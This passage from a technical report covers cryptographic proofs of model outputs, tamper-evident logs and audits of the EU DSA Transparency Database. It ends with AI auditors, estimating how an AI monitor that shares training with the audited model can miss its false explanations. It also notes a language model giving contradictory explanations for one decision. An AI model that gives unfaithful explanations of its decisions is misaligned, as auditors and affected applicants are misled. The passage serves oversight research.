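Proofs of other kinds of explanation can require far more processor time and storage. *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) describes a system that awards carbon credits to landowners when a network detects no loss of vegetation in satellite images. A landowner who disagrees can appeal to a jury, which can ask for a map of the parts of the image that influenced the network. The network tested had 463 parameters. Calculating the map took about 4 seconds, but proving it required 2.3 hours of processor time and a 35-gigabyte key file.

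A juror could check the finished proof in about half a second, but Esposito and colleagues estimate that the proof would save computation only with at least about 2,250 jurors. With fewer, it takes less computation for each juror to calculate the map. This comparison assumes jurors may run the network themselves, so a lender with no secret to protect should disclose its model instead of proving things about it.

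*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that handle much larger computations, proving that a committed language model produced a given output. These proofs take a lot of computation, partly because they have to account for every intermediate value as well as the result. The table compares these systems with the proofs of explanations. A token is a word or part of a word.

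| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExpProof* | A LIME explanation | About 500 to 700 parameters | 1.2 minutes |
| Esposito and colleagues | A map of the influential parts of an image | 463 parameters | 2.3 hours of processor time |
| zkGPT, in Xia and colleagues | One output | GPT-2 | 22 seconds |
| zkLLM, in Xia and colleagues | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
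| Attestable, in Xia and colleagues | Generated text | 31 billion parameters | 0.02 seconds per token |

A LIME explanation that uses 300 variations of the input, as in the ExpProof tests, requires proving 300 model outputs. At zkLLM's speed, the proofs for one applicant would take nearly three days.

A language model's own explanation takes much less computation to prove because it is just more generated text. At the speed reported by Attestable, a vendor of such proofs, a 200-token explanation would take about four seconds to prove. But the proof would show only that the committed model wrote those words, so both of Gemma 3 27B's contradictory explanations for the vacation loan would have passed.

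### Proving a property directly

An auditor who suspects discrimination may not need explanations, because some properties of a model can be proved while the model stays secret. *FairZK* (2025) proves a statement about a secret model's fairness, and produced a proof for a simple model of income data in 3 milliseconds. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves guarantees about a secret neural network's behaviour, and took 45 seconds for a network with three layers of 20 units. These proofs use whatever definition of fairness or good behaviour the parties chose, and they don't give applicants a reason for a refusal.

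Another approach keeps the model secret but gives the auditor some freedom to decide later what to ask. In ZkAudit, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the provider commits to its training data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request any calculation on the data and model, and the provider returns the result with a proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a narrower proof for language models, covering the score that a committed model achieves on texts the auditor has chosen. According to Xia and colleagues, the main steps of such a proof take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

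Other methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to its model and to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only the parts the checker asks for. Special hardware can also certify what a computer ran, but Xia and colleagues point out that everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. An auditor can also have several providers run the same calculation and investigate any disagreement, which works if at least one provider is honest.

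### Tamper-evident logs

All these checks need an accurate record of what the lender decided and told people at the time. A tamper-evident log does not stop a lender from altering old records, but it lets others detect the alteration. The simplest kind is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a log for the actions of AI agents, calculates each record's fingerprint from its content and the fingerprint before it:

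*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>i−1</sub>, *r*<sub>i</sub>)

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the content of record *i*. Suppose a lender has logged three versions of its letter to the example applicant, and later rewrites the second. The fingerprint of the second record changes, and so does that of the third. Anyone who kept the old fingerprint of the third record can see that the log no longer matches it.

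Checking a long chain from beginning to end is slow, so larger logs use a Merkle tree. It combines the records' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. To show that a record is in the log, the lender supplies one fingerprint from each level. A log of 80 million records has 27 levels, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a 3-kilobyte proof for a log of that size. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates of secure websites in such logs, already covers billions of them.

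Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, require the keeper of a log to prove that individual records are still there and that the current log is consistent with what auditors saw earlier. Auditors who saved an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect any later change to the records it covers, even if the keeper is dishonest. But a log still passes these checks if a lender entered false information from the start.

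Speed is rarely an obstacle to logging every decision. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a log that gives the caller a signed receipt for each one. Receipts took a median of 0.14 milliseconds if the system issued them before the record was safely on disk, and 16 milliseconds if it waited. If it doesn't wait, a crash can erase the record of a decision that has already taken effect. The system still handled about 240 decisions a second when it waited, or 20 million a day, which is ample for most lenders.

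A lender could print the receipt on the refusal letter. If the applicant later complained, an auditor could ask for the matching record, and its absence would show that the lender had removed it. But Beshane notes that the log does not prove that the model produced the decision, and that the holder of the signing key can leave out records before sealing them into the tree or show different versions of the log to different auditors. To detect different versions, auditors have to compare the fingerprints they received, or an independent witness has to publish them.

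Logs also conflict with privacy law, which may require the lender to delete personal data. *Mandato* stores fingerprints of sensitive values instead of the values, so the lender can reveal a value later if a dispute requires it. A fingerprint hides little when there are few possible values. Missed payments on the scorecard fall into only three bands, so anyone could calculate all three fingerprints and see which one matches, unless the lender adds a secret random number to each value before fingerprinting it.

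Deleting a whole record breaks the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) offers two solutions. The lender can keep the fingerprints and proofs for deleted records, or it can state a date before which nobody can check that the log is complete. The scorecard's specification calls for keeping records for three years. Its fingerprints take up little space, so the lender should keep them.

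## Auditing millions of explained decisions

When an online platform removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account in the EU, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. The database holds billions of these statements but none of the posts, so it is a good test of how much an auditor can learn from explanations alone.

### What platforms have to report

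The duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) lists what Article 17 requires in each statement. The platform must describe the restriction, where it applies, how long it lasts and the facts behind it. It must disclose whether software detected the content or made the decision. It must also name the law or contract term that the content broke, explain why the content broke it, and tell the user how to contest the decision. Article 24(5) requires platforms to send the statements to the European Commission without undue delay and without personal data.

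The European Commission's *API and Schema* divides the fields of a submission into three groups.

| Status | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Always compulsory | At least one restriction; the facts relied on, in free text; whether the content was illegal or against the platform's terms; a category of violation; the type of content; the dates of the content and the decision; the countries affected; what prompted the decision; whether detection was automated; whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated |
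| Compulsory in some cases | The law or contract term, and why the content broke it |
| Optional | Further categories, detailed keywords, the language of the content, and whether content that broke the terms was also illegal |

Platforms submit statements through a web form or directly from their own software, up to 100 at a time. If one statement in a batch has a missing or invalid entry, the database rejects the whole batch. This ensures that platforms fill in the compulsory fields, but not that the entries are truthful or useful. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes a statement whose compulsory field for the facts contained only "VIDE", the French word for "empty".

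The public copy omits the user's options for contesting the decision, which according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* matter only to that user. It also omits the content itself.

In early September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. The platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. By 16 November the total had passed 4.7 billion, according to Brandes. If that figure also covers 180 days, platforms were reporting about 26 million decisions a day. Under the Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), people can search for a statement for 180 days and download the daily files for 540 days. After that, only totals remain public, so an auditor who wants to follow a platform for several years has to save the files.

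### Comparing the statements with the platforms' own reports

The DSA also requires platforms to publish transparency reports, which give totals for the same kinds of decision. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, checked the database against these reports. They analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. The reports covered earlier periods that only partly overlapped with the 100 days, so small differences mean little, but some of the differences in reported automation were very large.

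| Platform | Automation in its transparency report | Automation in its statements |
|---|---|---|
| X | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts | None |
| Facebook | 94% of content removals | No fully automated decisions, but 99% had automated detection and a partly automated decision |
| TikTok | 45% of removals, excluding advertisements | 95% of removals |

Facebook's contradiction may come from how its owner, Meta, defines full automation. Meta has people check the accuracy of its software and may count this as human involvement in every decision. Trujillo and colleagues disagree, because nobody reviews the individual case before the software acts. The Commission's figure of 43% depends on such definitions, since each platform decides for itself what counts as fully automated.

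X's statements are harder to explain. According to the statements, people made every decision without software, always on the day the content appeared, and 99.8% of the decisions concerned synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. But in X's transparency report, the most common content violations were violent speech and abuse. The report also listed about 2.05 million actions over 54 days, while X submitted only 466,400 statements in 100 days.

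This audit left out the longest free-text fields, where platforms can explain a decision in their own words. Kaushal and colleagues read those fields in 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, in a sample that also included shops and app stores. Google Shopping, which submitted over half of the statements, described the facts with the same standard text 99.5% of the time. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed an investigation on its own initiative. Facebook cited section 3.2 whenever it cited its terms. AliExpress was an exception, and told one seller that a product's brand name had been selected incorrectly, which the seller could fix.

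Kaushal and colleagues also found that 99.8% of statements relied on the platform's terms and 0.2% on the law. They question whether generic texts meet the DSA's requirement for a clear and specific statement, but conclude that the question needs more research.

More recently, Brandes examined a very small sample of 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms, with 23 from a single day. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes then checked its grades. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and under a stricter reading the number was 24. The sample gives each platform equal weight, so it cannot show how common the problem is in the whole database.

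The database's design may encourage vague reasons. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the database's categories overlap. The category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" includes age restrictions and banned goods, which also have their own categories. Because it fits anything the terms prohibit, a platform could always choose it and never be wrong. It was the most common category on the Commission's home page in September 2026.

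### Whether reporting has improved

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.58 billion statements made by the same eight platforms between March and October 2024. The platforms had told the Commission about special measures to protect the European Parliament elections that June. The paper finds no clear change in the number of decisions, or the delay in making them, before, during and after the election period.

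The one exception was a surge on LinkedIn on 11 September, when the platform acted against comments containing election misinformation about 45 days after they were posted. The researchers could link this surge to the elections because LinkedIn had used a specific category, but the reasons given for most of the other surges they examined were too vague to show whether they were related. They caution that the lack of a visible change does not prove the platforms did nothing, since some protective measures do not produce statements of reasons.

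Tessa and colleagues also compared the first 100 days of the database with the last 100 days of this period. The platforms' average use of a vague category, "scope of platform service", had barely fallen, from 42.7% to 41.0%. X still reported almost no automation and no delay. On 10 May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements in which the moderation date came before the publication date. These were only about 0.1% of its statements for that day, but a simple check would have caught them.

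The Commission changed the rules on 1 July 2025 so that the database and the transparency reports use the same categories. It expected this to make large-scale consistency checks possible (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci ran such checks on 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025 (*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, 2026). The table shows how many actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and its two columns should match.

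| Platform | In the database | In the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The median delay between a decision and its submission was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. X's statements had the same implausible features as in 2023, yet its transparency report was among the best of the eight. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X produce the statements and the report. The common format made contradictions easier to find, but most of the problems found in the earlier audits remained.

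Some platforms explain their practices in their transparency reports. LinkedIn and Pinterest, for example, record only the breach of terms when content breaks both the law and their terms. Snapchat reports its software's accuracy by country instead of by language because it does not generally track the language of content. These explanations do not account for X's contradictions. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, and Tessa and colleagues list its poor transparency among the causes. In 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Facebook and Instagram, partly over risks to elections.

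### What the missing posts prevent

*Trading nuance for scale?*, which analysed 439 million statements from the database, concludes that researchers and civil society can use it despite its shortcomings. They can check whether platforms fill in the fields, whether dates and totals agree, and how long decisions take to appear, but not whether the stated reason was the real one.

Suppose a platform removes a video and gives harassment as the reason. Researchers cannot watch the video to check whether it contains an insult. They also cannot cut the insult and rerun the platform's software to see whether it would still remove the video. The statement would look the same if the software had reacted to the speaker's dialect instead.

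Brandes demonstrated the general problem with an invented record of a disputed decision. A false version of the record, which changed a dissenting vote to agreement and so made the decision unanimous, passed all four of the automatic checks Brandes had designed. Only a comparison with a separate log could have exposed it. According to the 2026 audit by Trujillo and colleagues, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) similarly proposes comparing the DSA database with platforms' internal data as well as their reports.

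Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a way to get such data, though researchers have faced substantial obstacles in using it. With the posts, they could judge whether the stated reasons were plausible. To find out whether those reasons drove the decisions, they would also need to re-run the software.

### Sampling decisions to re-run

An auditor who may re-run a system can learn a great deal from a few hundred decisions. The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrations based on standard formulas, and do not come from the audits above. The number of random cases needed to estimate a rate is

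*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *p* is the expected rate, *E* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. In the prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues, about 6 to 9% of the larger models' explanations misled every observer, so 7% is a reasonable first guess for *p*. For a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.0004, or about 625 cases.

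The sample size an auditor needs hardly depends on the total number of decisions. It is 588 cases for 10,000 decisions and about 625 for either a million or 4.7 billion. If the auditor only wants to show that misleading explanations are rare, 300 cases with no failures are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. But at 26 million decisions a day, a rate just under 1% could still mean more than 250,000 misleading explanations daily.

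These figures depend on every decision having had the same chance of selection and on the auditor classifying each explanation correctly. The margin also depends on the guess of 7%. If the true rate were 20%, 625 cases would give a margin of about 3 points.

The audit could proceed in five steps:

1. *Fix the list.* The platform commits to a complete log of its decisions for the period, and the auditor compares its length with the totals in the transparency report. If X's report is right, nobody could draw any of its 20.87 million own-initiative actions from the public database.
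2. *Draw the cases.* The auditor picks them with random numbers that the platform could not have predicted when it committed to the log.
3. *Repeat each decision.* The auditor runs the stored version of the system on the stored input and checks that the decision is the same.
4. *Test the reason.* The auditor changes what the explanation cites, then changes other things that it does not mention, and sees which changes affect the decision. The auditor must define a misleading explanation before seeing any results.
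5. *Account for every case.* If the platform cannot supply a file, the auditor reports the gap and does not draw a replacement.

The last step matters because a platform could otherwise leave out its most embarrassing files. Suppose 40 of the 625 files are missing and 44 of the other 585 contain misleading explanations. The misleading share of the sample is then between 7.0%, if all the missing explanations were sound, and 13.4%, if none were.

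An auditor would learn little about most platforms from a single random sample of the whole EU database. In the proportions that Kaushal and colleagues found in 2023, about 326 of the 625 cases would come from Google Shopping and probably none from LinkedIn. An auditor who wants the same precision for each platform needs 625 cases from each, or about 229,000 for all 367. The same precision for a group of users whose explanations may be worse than average, such as speakers of a minority language, also requires 625 cases from that group.

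Re-running a decision also works only when software made it. Platforms marked more than half of the decisions in the database as partly automated or not automated, and an auditor can't re-run a human moderator's judgment. In those cases, the auditor can give the same material to other moderators, which would show how consistent the decisions are but not why the original moderator made them.

### What an audit would cost

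CHIVE, the automated system that investigates odd behaviour in language models, costs one or two dollars per investigation. At that price, the testing for an audit would cost:

| Audit | Cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, to show a rate below about 1% | 300 | $300 to $600 |
| A 7% rate to within 2 points | 625 | $625 to $1,250 |
| The same for each of 367 platforms | 229,375 | about $230,000 to $460,000 |
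| Every statement in the November 2026 total | 4.7 billion | $4.7 billion to $9.4 billion |

These figures indicate only the rough scale, because the two tasks differ. CHIVE searches for an unknown cause, while an auditor starts with a random decision and a stated reason, which may take less work to test because it is already a specific claim. But if the reason is false, finding the real one requires a search like CHIVE's. CHIVE also works on text, while a platform's decision may concern an hour of video.

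The price leaves out storage, legal work, secure access to the platform's systems and human review. Reviewing 200 cases by hand at half an hour each would take 100 hours and probably cost more than the automated tests on all 625. Even so, auditing a sample is cheap enough that a large platform has little excuse to go unaudited because of cost. Getting permission to re-run the platform's system is likely to be harder than paying for the audit.

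### AI systems as auditors

AI systems can read more explanations than people can. They can also work in many languages, which matters in a database where Kaushal and colleagues found that TikTok gave its grounds in 31 languages and AliExpress mostly in Chinese. A language model can also recognise when a field contains text but no reason, which an automatic check for empty fields would miss.

Language models' judgements need checking too. Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, match passages from platforms' terms to the database's categories, then compared its labels for 75 passages with those of one human reader. Only 30% of the specific categories the model assigned matched the reader's, and the model found 43% of those the reader had assigned. The reader had no legal training and the categories overlap, so the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement came from the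 model's errors. The researchers treat the model's output as exploratory.

An AI auditor's mistakes can distort the estimated rate however large the sample is. Suppose it catches 90% of misleading explanations but also flags 5% of sound ones. If 7% of explanations are misleading, it will flag 0.07 × 0.90 + 0.93 × 0.05, or about 11%. The auditor can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

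Here the result is (0.1095 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 7%. To estimate the catch rate, people have to check some of the explanations the AI system passed as well as some it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones can't show what it missed.

An AI auditor may also share weaknesses with the system it audits. Two language models with similar training may both find a false explanation convincing, so the auditor may fail in the same cases as the audited model.

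An auditor could measure this overlap with explanations that are known to be false. Re-running a decision shows which factors affected it, and the auditor can then write an explanation that cites a factor with no effect. Both models judge the explanations separately, mixed with true ones so that they can't succeed by rejecting everything. These invented results are for 400 false explanations:

| | AI auditor accepts | AI auditor rejects |
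|---|---|---|
| Audited model accepts | 24 | 16 |
| Audited model rejects | 16 | 344 |

Each model wrongly accepts 40 of the 400 false explanations, or 10%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false explanation in about 4 cases, but they do so in 24. The AI auditor therefore misses 60% of the false explanations that the audited model accepts and only 4% of the others. The correlation between their errors, calculated with the same formula as Phi-CCT, is 0.56.

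Some false explanations are hard for anyone to detect, so people should judge the same set. If they reject most of the 24, the two models probably share a weakness, and the auditor should try a model from another family. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this test can't replace human checks on a random sample of real explanations.

An AI auditor is most likely to share the audited model's errors when it only reads explanations and judges whether they are convincing. If it also edits the post and re-runs the platform's system, its verdict depends on what the system does. It could still overlook the same factor as the audited model when choosing what to edit, so people should choose some of the edits.
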